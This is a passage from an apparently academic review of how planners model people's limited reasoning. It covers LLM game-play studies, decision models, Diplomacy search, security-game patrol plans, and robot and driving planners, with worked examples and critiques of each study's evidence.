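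Teo also tested whether models change their behaviour during a game, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model almost always contributed as much as before. Teo concludes that each model uses a single level of reasoning throughout the game.

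The evidence for unchanging behaviour is better than the evidence for a particular level of reasoning. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, whatever the others do, so in the level-k model every selfish player above level 0 contributes nothing. In the guessing game, the largest model almost always guessed 44.4, which doesn't match any level if level 0 guesses 50. The 3-billion-parameter model's guess changed from 0.9 to 44.5 when Teo stored its weights with eight bits instead of four, and numerical precision would be a strange reason for depth of reasoning to change. Teo's paper is also a working draft about one older family of models, and it cites a benchmark in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round.

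Models that stand in for a population also have to reproduce the differences between people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, spread Teo's guesses around one number but did not produce the several clusters seen in human guesses. Combining models with different settings raised the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

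### Responding to an opponent's level

A language model could also serve as the planner, but it would have to work out how far the other person reasons. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They designed four games in which nearly every level up to 10 has its own action. When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen chose the correct reply in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41 to 54 percent, but its wrong replies were usually just one step short.

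In another condition, the models were given 30 of the opponent's past choices, generated by noisy best response, instead of a description. At the lowest level of noise, accuracy was 81 to 91 percent in a version of the 11–20 game and 55 to 66 percent in a ring version. It was 10 to 18 percent in an auction and below 3 percent in a bargaining game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring a level from behaviour than at responding to one they have been told.

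The study's scoring may exaggerate the difficulty. In the bargaining game, each player demands a number from 1 to 20. If the demands total at most 20, both players receive what they demanded. If the total is higher, the player with the lower demand receives 80 percent of that demand and the other receives nothing. A level-1 opponent aims for 19, and the study counts only a demand of 18 as the correct reply. But with this much noise, the opponent demands 19 only about 41 percent of the time and otherwise usually demands less. A demand of 18 would therefore earn about 5.9 on average and a demand of 15 about 10.5, yet the study would count a model that chose 15 as wrong.

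In this version of the 11–20 game, a level-1 opponent takes the level-1 action about 96 percent of the time, so the correct reply is also the most profitable, and accuracy stayed high. The low scores elsewhere may partly reflect sensible replies to noisy opponents. For planning, those replies matter more than labelling the opponent correctly.

### Readable programs and decision models

Learned models can be readable. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used data from 411 people who had played up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B play the same opponents. The search system AlphaEvolve then used a language model to rewrite short programs repeatedly, favouring those that predicted a player's choices well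 and were easy to understand.

The best program predicted people about as well as a recurrent neural network, and better than a learning model from behavioural game theory. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the simplest program that did almost as well for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The equivalent programs for the two Gemini models also track how the opponent's next move depends on the last one, and GPT 5.1's program uses an even larger table. This may explain why these three models won more often than people and found the opponents' patterns sooner. Programs that suited people predicted the language models less well, and vice versa.

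Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how players choose. The human program also describes an average player, so a planner would still need a way to adapt it to an individual.

Decision models, a newer alternative to language models, return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Planners need predictions in the form of probabilities. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. It focuses mainly on four leading decision models: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and one from Perplexity.

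In a set of economic games, these four decision models came closer to the distribution of human choices than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. But the researchers had grouped the possible answers into ten bins, and giving every bin the same probability did almost as well. The best decision model beat this even split by only 2.4 percent of the range of answers, and Jev did worse than the even split. The language models did worse than it by about 8 to 18 percent of the range because they kept giving similar answers, though they were better than the decision models at giving the most typical human answers.

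These games mostly measure generosity, trust and attitudes to risk, so they reveal little about depth of reasoning. The models also probably did better because they had seen the published data in training. A comparison of job choices is more relevant to precision. People's choices shifted gradually with the wage gap between two jobs, as the logit formula predicts. The leading decision models reproduced this, while language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. Neither reproduced the 25 to 30 percent of applicants who seemed to choose without paying attention.

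### Search that stays close to human play

A planner can also combine a learned predictor with an explicit parameter. Researchers did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and need each other's support to win. A program that only imitates people copies their mistakes, and one that learns only by playing against itself may adopt conventions that people don't follow.

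Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore let a program search for better moves but penalised it for departing from human habits. If τ(a) is the probability that an imitating network gives to action a, and u(a) is the action's expected payoff, the search chooses the probabilities π that maximise

Σₐ π(a)u(a) − κ Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

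The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. The parameter κ is the strength of the pull towards human play. (The Diplomacy papers call it λ, but it works in the opposite direction to precision.) The solution is

π(a) = τ(a) exp(u(a)/κ) / Σ_b τ(b) exp(u(b)/κ).

If τ gives every action the same probability, this is the logit formula with a precision of 1/κ. Otherwise, it is a quantal response weighted by how often people choose each action. As κ approaches zero, the player best responds, and as κ grows, the player imitates people. Suppose people attack 20 percent of the time and support a neighbour 80 percent of the time, and attacking is worth 2 units more than supporting. The probability of attacking is then 93 percent at κ = 0.5, 65 percent at κ = 1 and 29 percent at κ = 4.

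The payoffs depend on what the other players do, and the search models those players in the same way, so it has to adjust the probabilities of everyone's moves repeatedly. In Diplomacy, the resulting policy predicted human moves as accurately as imitation learning did and played much better.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced the single κ with a distribution β. The predicted probability of an action becomes

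P(a) = Σ_κ β(κ)π_κ(a).

With equal weights on the three values above, the probability of an attack is 62 percent. The distribution lets the program account for both opponents who follow habit closely and opponents who calculate more. The researchers used this search to train an agent called Diplodocus and entered two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. A rating model that adjusted for opponents' strength ranked them first and third.

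This is strong evidence that a planner can benefit from combining learned habits with explicit calculation. It doesn't show how much the distribution over κ contributed, because Diplodocus also learned from many games against itself. The method also needs a large archive of human games, and it fixes the distribution in advance instead of estimating κ for each opponent. A planner could make that estimate by updating the distribution with Bayes' rule. If κ were equally likely to be 0.5 or 4, seeing one attack would raise the probability that it is 0.5 from 50 to 76 percent.

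Other hybrids learn different parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues used a network to set the precision for each game, and REWAM uses networks to generate the actions at each level.

### A fair comparison

Most of these studies test a learned predictor on the kind of game it was trained on, which favours flexible models. A harder test would train both kinds of model on payoff tables, then have them predict choices in guessing games, bargaining and simulated driving. Both would receive the same few choices, perhaps five, from each new person before making predictions. The comparison should include a network designed to adapt to a person's earlier choices, and a model that predicts the population average for everyone. If the network kept its advantage in the new games, designers of planners would have little reason to prefer explicit parameters for prediction.

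The researchers should also measure how well a planner does with each model, since the more accurate prediction doesn't always lead to the better decision. In the merging example, merging is worthwhile if the other driver has more than a 75 percent chance of yielding. Suppose the true chance is 80 percent, and one model predicts 74 percent and another 95 percent. The first model is more accurate, but its planner waits and gains nothing, while the second model's planner merges and gains 2 on average. If the driver yielded only 70 percent of the time, a planner using the same 95 percent prediction would lose 2 on average. The test therefore needs many drivers, and they must react to the planner in real time, because a recording can't show what a driver would have done if the planner had acted differently.

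## Do models of human limits produce better plans?

A planner that doesn't model people's limits can instead assume that they act rationally, or guard against the worst thing they could do. In the merging example, a rational driver would yield to a car that commits to merging, so a planner that assumes rational play merges at once. Before merging, a planner that models human limits watches for signs that the driver will yield. A planner that guards against the worst case never merges, because it is always possible that the driver won't yield.

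Planning for rational play requires no data on people's mistakes, and no other plan does better against someone who is rational. A planner with a model of human limits can benefit from predictable mistakes and protect itself against harmful ones. A worst-case plan offers a guarantee that holds whatever people do, which is valuable when data are scarce and losses could be severe. However, it gives up gains to guard against things people hardly ever do.

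### Patrols against human attackers

Researchers have compared all three policies on real people in security games. A defender has too few guards to cover every target, and an attacker picks one target after learning how likely each is to have a guard. If a guard covers target i with probability xᵢ, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is

Aᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the reward for a successful attack and Pᵢ the penalty for getting caught. The defender's expected payoff, Dᵢ, has the same form, with a reward for stopping the attack and a penalty for failing to. The attacker already knows the defender's strategy and has nothing to guess, so these games test the precision λ but not depth of reasoning.

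In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, a 2011 paper, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced efficient ways to plan against attackers who respond quantally. The defender chooses the coverage that maximises

Σᵢ qᵢDᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability, by the logit formula, that an attacker chooses target i.

Their extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), tested such plans in an online game modelled on Los Angeles airport, with three guards and eight gates. The game had seven versions with different payoffs, and 80 to 91 people played against each plan in each version, earning a cent per point. The table gives the defender's average payoff in three versions, calculated from the published coverage and choices.

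| What the plan assumes about attackers | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are rational | −1.59 | −0.15 | −0.67 |
| They do whatever hurts the defender most | −0.55 | −0.19 | −1.18 |
| They respond quantally, with λ = 0.76 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.05 |

The quantal plan did significantly better than the worst-case plan in all seven games and better than the rational plan in six. A λ of 0.55, estimated from a separate group of 80 people, worked about as well as 0.76, which came from older data.

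The rational plan did badly in game 1 because of how it treats ties. It covers the gates so that all eight are worth about 1.65 to the attacker, on the assumption that the attacker will then pick the one that is best for the defender. That was gate 6, where an attack would have earned the defender 2.67 on average, but only 23 percent of players chose it. The most popular choice, with 36 percent, was gate 8, where an attacker could gain only 2 points but would meet a guard 7 percent of the time. The defender lost an average of 4.02 on attacks there.

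The quantal model's advantage came from predicting much more accurately how choices would spread over the eight gates, which a defender needs to know when dividing guards among them. The distance between predicted and actual shares, which is zero for a perfect prediction, was 0.23 for the quantal model and 0.76 for the rational one. The quantal model was no better at predicting individual choices. Both models rank the gates by expected payoff, so they have the same most likely target, and 67 percent of choices were for some other gate.

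### Limiting losses without estimating λ

The quantal plan still depends on having the right model of attackers' mistakes. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a plan called MATCH that needs no such model. If q is the attacker's best target, the defender maximises D_q subject to

D_q − Dⱼ ≤ β(A_q − Aⱼ)

for every other target j that doesn't have a guard all the time. With β = 1, an attacker's mistake can never cost the defender more than it costs the attacker. A very large β gives the rational plan, and β = 0 gives the worst-case guarantee. The rational plan for game 1 clearly breaks the rule at β = 1. An attacker who switches from gate 6 to gate 8 loses almost nothing, while the defender loses 6.69.

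Pita and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and compared MATCH with the quantal plan in 104 games, which 363 people played a total of 8,823 times. MATCH did significantly better in two of the four games taken from the earlier work, and in one of those two the quantal plan earned an average of −0.29. In the 100 new games, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52.

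A statistical test rejected the quantal model's predictions in 83 of the 100 new games. Between 25 and 42 people played each game, too few to detect small prediction errors, so many of the model's errors must have been large. Even where the test did not reject the model, the quantal plan won only three games and lost two.

One possible reason was that a λ of 0.75 didn't suit every game. The researchers took 15 of the games that the quantal plan had lost, estimated λ separately for each, and had 41 people play them again. The new estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still did significantly better in eight games, and the quantal plan in none. The test again rejected the quantal model in all 15 games, so a bad estimate of λ was not the only problem. Because the quantal plan had already lost all 15 games, these results don't show how often it would lose in general with a well-chosen λ.

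### What attracts attackers

In game 1, no value of λ can explain the popularity of gate 8. The rational plan made all the gates about equally valuable, so the logit formula predicts about an eighth of attackers to choose each one. People seem to have disliked guards more than expected payoffs justified.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit formula but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum,

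Uᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ.

With λ set to 1, the choices of 33 people in ten games gave estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Ten percentage points more coverage therefore deterred people as much as losing 2.7 points of reward, whatever the payoffs at the gate. The same increase lowers the expected payoff ten times as much at a gate with payoffs of 10 and −10 as at one with payoffs of 1 and −1.

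These weights predict that 46 percent of attackers will choose gate 8 under the rational plan for game 1. The actual figure was 36 percent, so this prediction is much closer than an eighth. But the weights also predict that 2 percent will choose gate 6, and 23 percent did. In 100 other games, the weighted model's predictions passed the test of fit 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the ordinary quantal model.

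Better predictions also led to higher payoffs for the defender. Nguyen and colleagues ran several experiments, in which 547 people played 11,102 times. The table shows how many games had one plan earning the defender significantly more than the other. The researchers chose the 22 sets of payoffs because the plans differed in them, so the difference would probably be smaller in a typical game.

| Players | Rival of the weighted plan | Weighted plan better | No clear difference | Rival better |
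|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with the weighted model and a tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| 27 intelligence experts, 8 gates | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The second row weakens the case for choosing between a model and a robust rule. When MATCH used the weighted model both to measure attackers' losses and to choose β, most of the weighted plan's advantage disappeared. Much of the gain therefore came from knowing what attracted people, and either kind of plan could use that knowledge. The gains were also often small. In the first comparison, the weighted plan had the higher average in 16 games, but in 8 of them it led by less than 0.4 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

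The experts came from an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, but they were still far from rational. The weighted plan earned more than a plan that assumed rational attackers in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller against the experts, perhaps because its weights were estimated from other people's choices. New weights estimated from 388 choices seem to have helped in the 24-gate games.

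Players in all these experiments opened gates on a screen for small sums of money, but security agencies also use such games to plan real patrols. Yang and colleagues mention ARMOR, a program for Los Angeles airport, and PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard has used for port patrols, but they describe moving their own results from the laboratory to the field as future work. An agency's decision to use a program isn't evidence that the program stops more attacks than another plan would, and attacks on ports and airports are too rare to compare plans by counting them.

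Wildlife patrols would make a better field test, because poachers strike often and leave snares behind. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that forest protection could supply enough data to fit their weights. But a patrol may find more snares because it searched in better places or because there was more poaching. A convincing test would randomly assign plans to similar areas and count the remaining snares in a separate search.

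### When the person stops fitting the model

In security games each attack is a single choice, so the defender can't correct its model during play, but a robot can correct its model as it watches someone move. In confidence-aware planning, developed by Jaime Fisac, David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, the planner infers λ while the person moves and widens its predictions when the person stops fitting the model.

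Suppose a robot is programmed to assume that a pedestrian is heading for a doorway, and that each step towards it is worth 2 units more to the pedestrian than a step to the left or right. The robot starts with a probability of 90 percent for λ = 2 and 10 percent for λ = 0.1, so it predicts that the next step will be towards the doorway with a probability of about 91 percent. The pedestrian then steps left twice. Two such steps are very unlikely at λ = 2, so the probability of λ = 0.1 rises to 97 percent. The robot now predicts a step towards the doorway with a probability of 40 percent and a step to each side with 30 percent, so it should keep clear of all three paths.

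But the pedestrian may be stepping precisely, to walk round a puddle that the robot's model leaves out. This robot can explain unexpected steps only by lowering λ, so a low λ can mean either a bad model or an erratic person. The pattern of errors can help to tell which. Someone with a λ of 0.1 would step left three times in a row only 3 percent of the time, while someone avoiding a puddle might well do so. After a run like that, the robot should consider other goals.

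In one of the 15 repeated security games, for example, the re-estimated λ was 0.01, which implies that people attacked the gates almost at random. The test rejected that prediction too, so their choices had a pattern that the model did not capture.

Wider predictions are usually safer than confident wrong ones, but they don't guarantee safety. If the pedestrian is certain to keep going left, into the robot's path, giving that a 30 percent chance is a serious underestimate. Wide predictions can also make a robot so cautious that it stops whenever it is unsure.

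*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) presents a compromise between trusting the most likely explanation and guarding against all of them. The planner makes a separate plan for each goal the person might have, but all the plans begin with the same actions until the time when it predicts the goal will be clear. A car approaching a jaywalker can then slow down gently and keep open the option of passing on either side. If the planner predicted that the pedestrian's direction would never become clear, the car would have to brake hard, because either side of the road might be blocked. Peters and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and assumed that the pedestrian was rational, so it would still need a model of human error.

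### A teammate who may give way

A person's willingness to adopt a robot's way of doing a task is another hidden variable that has improved results with real people. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues had a robot infer this willingness while it and a person carried a table through a door. They could turn the table either way. One way was better because it let the robot's sensor face the door, but the person didn't know this.

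When the person and the robot disagree, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability α. The robot starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely values of α. If the person could have switched but keeps their own direction, Bayes' rule multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α. Ignoring random slips, the expected chance of a switch falls from 50 to 25 percent after one refusal and to 17 percent after a second. Eventually the robot gives in so that they can finish the task.

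The 69 participants all preferred the worse direction at first. They did the task online, clicking buttons and watching videos of the table turning. Of the 23 who worked with this robot, 13 ended up using the better direction, compared with 6 of the 23 who worked with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants rated the two robots' performance about equally.

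A third robot always insisted on the better direction, so everyone who worked with it had to adopt that direction to finish. It was the best of the three judged on the table's direction alone, but people trusted it significantly less than the robot that inferred α, though they were not clearly less satisfied. How much the inference itself contributed is also uncertain, because the study had no robot that insisted for a few turns and then gave in without inferring α.

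In a pilot study with 30 people, a wrong model of human behaviour misled such a robot. The robot assumed that people reacted only to its previous action. In 23 percent of cases, the robot and the person kept changing direction at the same time, so they still disagreed. When a person went back to their original direction, the robot took this as following its own last move and judged them to be adaptable. Nikolaidis and colleagues fixed this by extending the model's memory to three steps.

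### Recorded and simulated traffic

Atrisha Sarkar and Krzysztof Czarnecki compared quantal level-k models with noisy equilibrium models on recorded traffic. A comparison like this can show which model predicts drivers' behaviour better, but not which would produce better plans.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called Bayesian iterative best response with simulated drivers, who can respond to the planner, unlike recorded ones. A neural network proposes several paths for each nearby vehicle, and another program proposes paths for the automated car. The planner then makes ten passes through the vehicles. For each vehicle in turn, it multiplies the weight of each path by exp(cR), where R is the path's reward given the other vehicles' current weights.

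The method has no explicit depth or precision, but c works much like a precision. After all the rounds, each path's weight is its original probability times an exponential of c times its total reward, which resembles the habit-weighted quantal response from the Diplomacy research. The planner sets c separately for each vehicle, using Bayes' rule to compare how well the adjusted prediction and the network's original prediction matched the vehicle's latest movement. If the adjusted prediction did badly, c falls and the planner relies more on the original one. This may be a better fallback than random behaviour, which a low λ assumes.

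The table compares the method with SPDM, the planner that supplied the car's paths. SPDM assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. The simulated drivers here came from a model trained on human driving. Higher scores are better.

| Test | SPDM | With iterative best response |
|---|---|---|
| Broad set of scenarios (Val14) | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| Random scenarios | 89.50 | 86.50 |
| Hard scenarios | 75.01 | 75.72 |
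| Lane changes in traffic | 63.40 | 70.03 |

Modelling how other drivers respond helped most in lane changes, where the car needs their cooperation, although that test had only 30 scenarios. It made the results worse in the first two tests, which are mostly routine driving. With simpler simulated drivers that follow fixed rules, a modified version of the method was slightly better than SPDM in routine driving but led by only half a point in lane changes. The size of the benefit therefore seems to depend on how the other drivers behave.

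More sophisticated prediction did not always produce better plans either. Distelzweig and colleagues tried a network that predicts all the vehicles together, including their interactions, and scores fell in all four tests. They suggest that such a network fixes one outcome of the interaction in advance, which leaves the planner less freedom to choose another. Setting c from the evidence improved one measure of safety, the time left before a possible collision, but had no consistent effect on the others.

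These results can't show how the planner would do among real drivers. In the 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues criticise popular driving simulators for relying on simple rules or replayed recordings, which miss much of how drivers differ and adapt. A planner that does well in such a simulator may have learned to handle behaviour that real drivers don't show.

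### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests whether a planner does better by inferring each person's depth and precision than by using the population average. In the security games, the three policies were tested against real people, but they used the same λ or the same weights for every attacker. The Diplomacy agent did not adapt to individuals either. The penny-matching program and Tian and colleagues' driving planner did adapt, but neither was compared with an alternative that used a population average.

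A proper test would have the same people drive against five planners in a simulator. One would assume rational play, one would guard against the worst case, and one would limit losses as MATCH does. The other two would use quantal level-k, one with fixed population shares for each level and one that updates those shares for each driver. All five would need the same limit on collision risk, since otherwise a difference in safety might come from the limit rather than the driver model. The researchers would record how well each planner predicted people, but judge it by merging times, collisions and the delay to the other driver.

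Such a test would have to be large. In the merging example, watching the driver twice and merging only after two yields earns about 0.5 more on average than always waiting, which is what a planner with only the population average would do. But a single merge earns 10 if the driver yields and −30 if not, so results vary widely. Even if the model were exactly right, researchers would need more than 3,000 encounters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. Fewer would be enough if they chose situations in which the planners would act differently, as the security researchers did when they picked their games.
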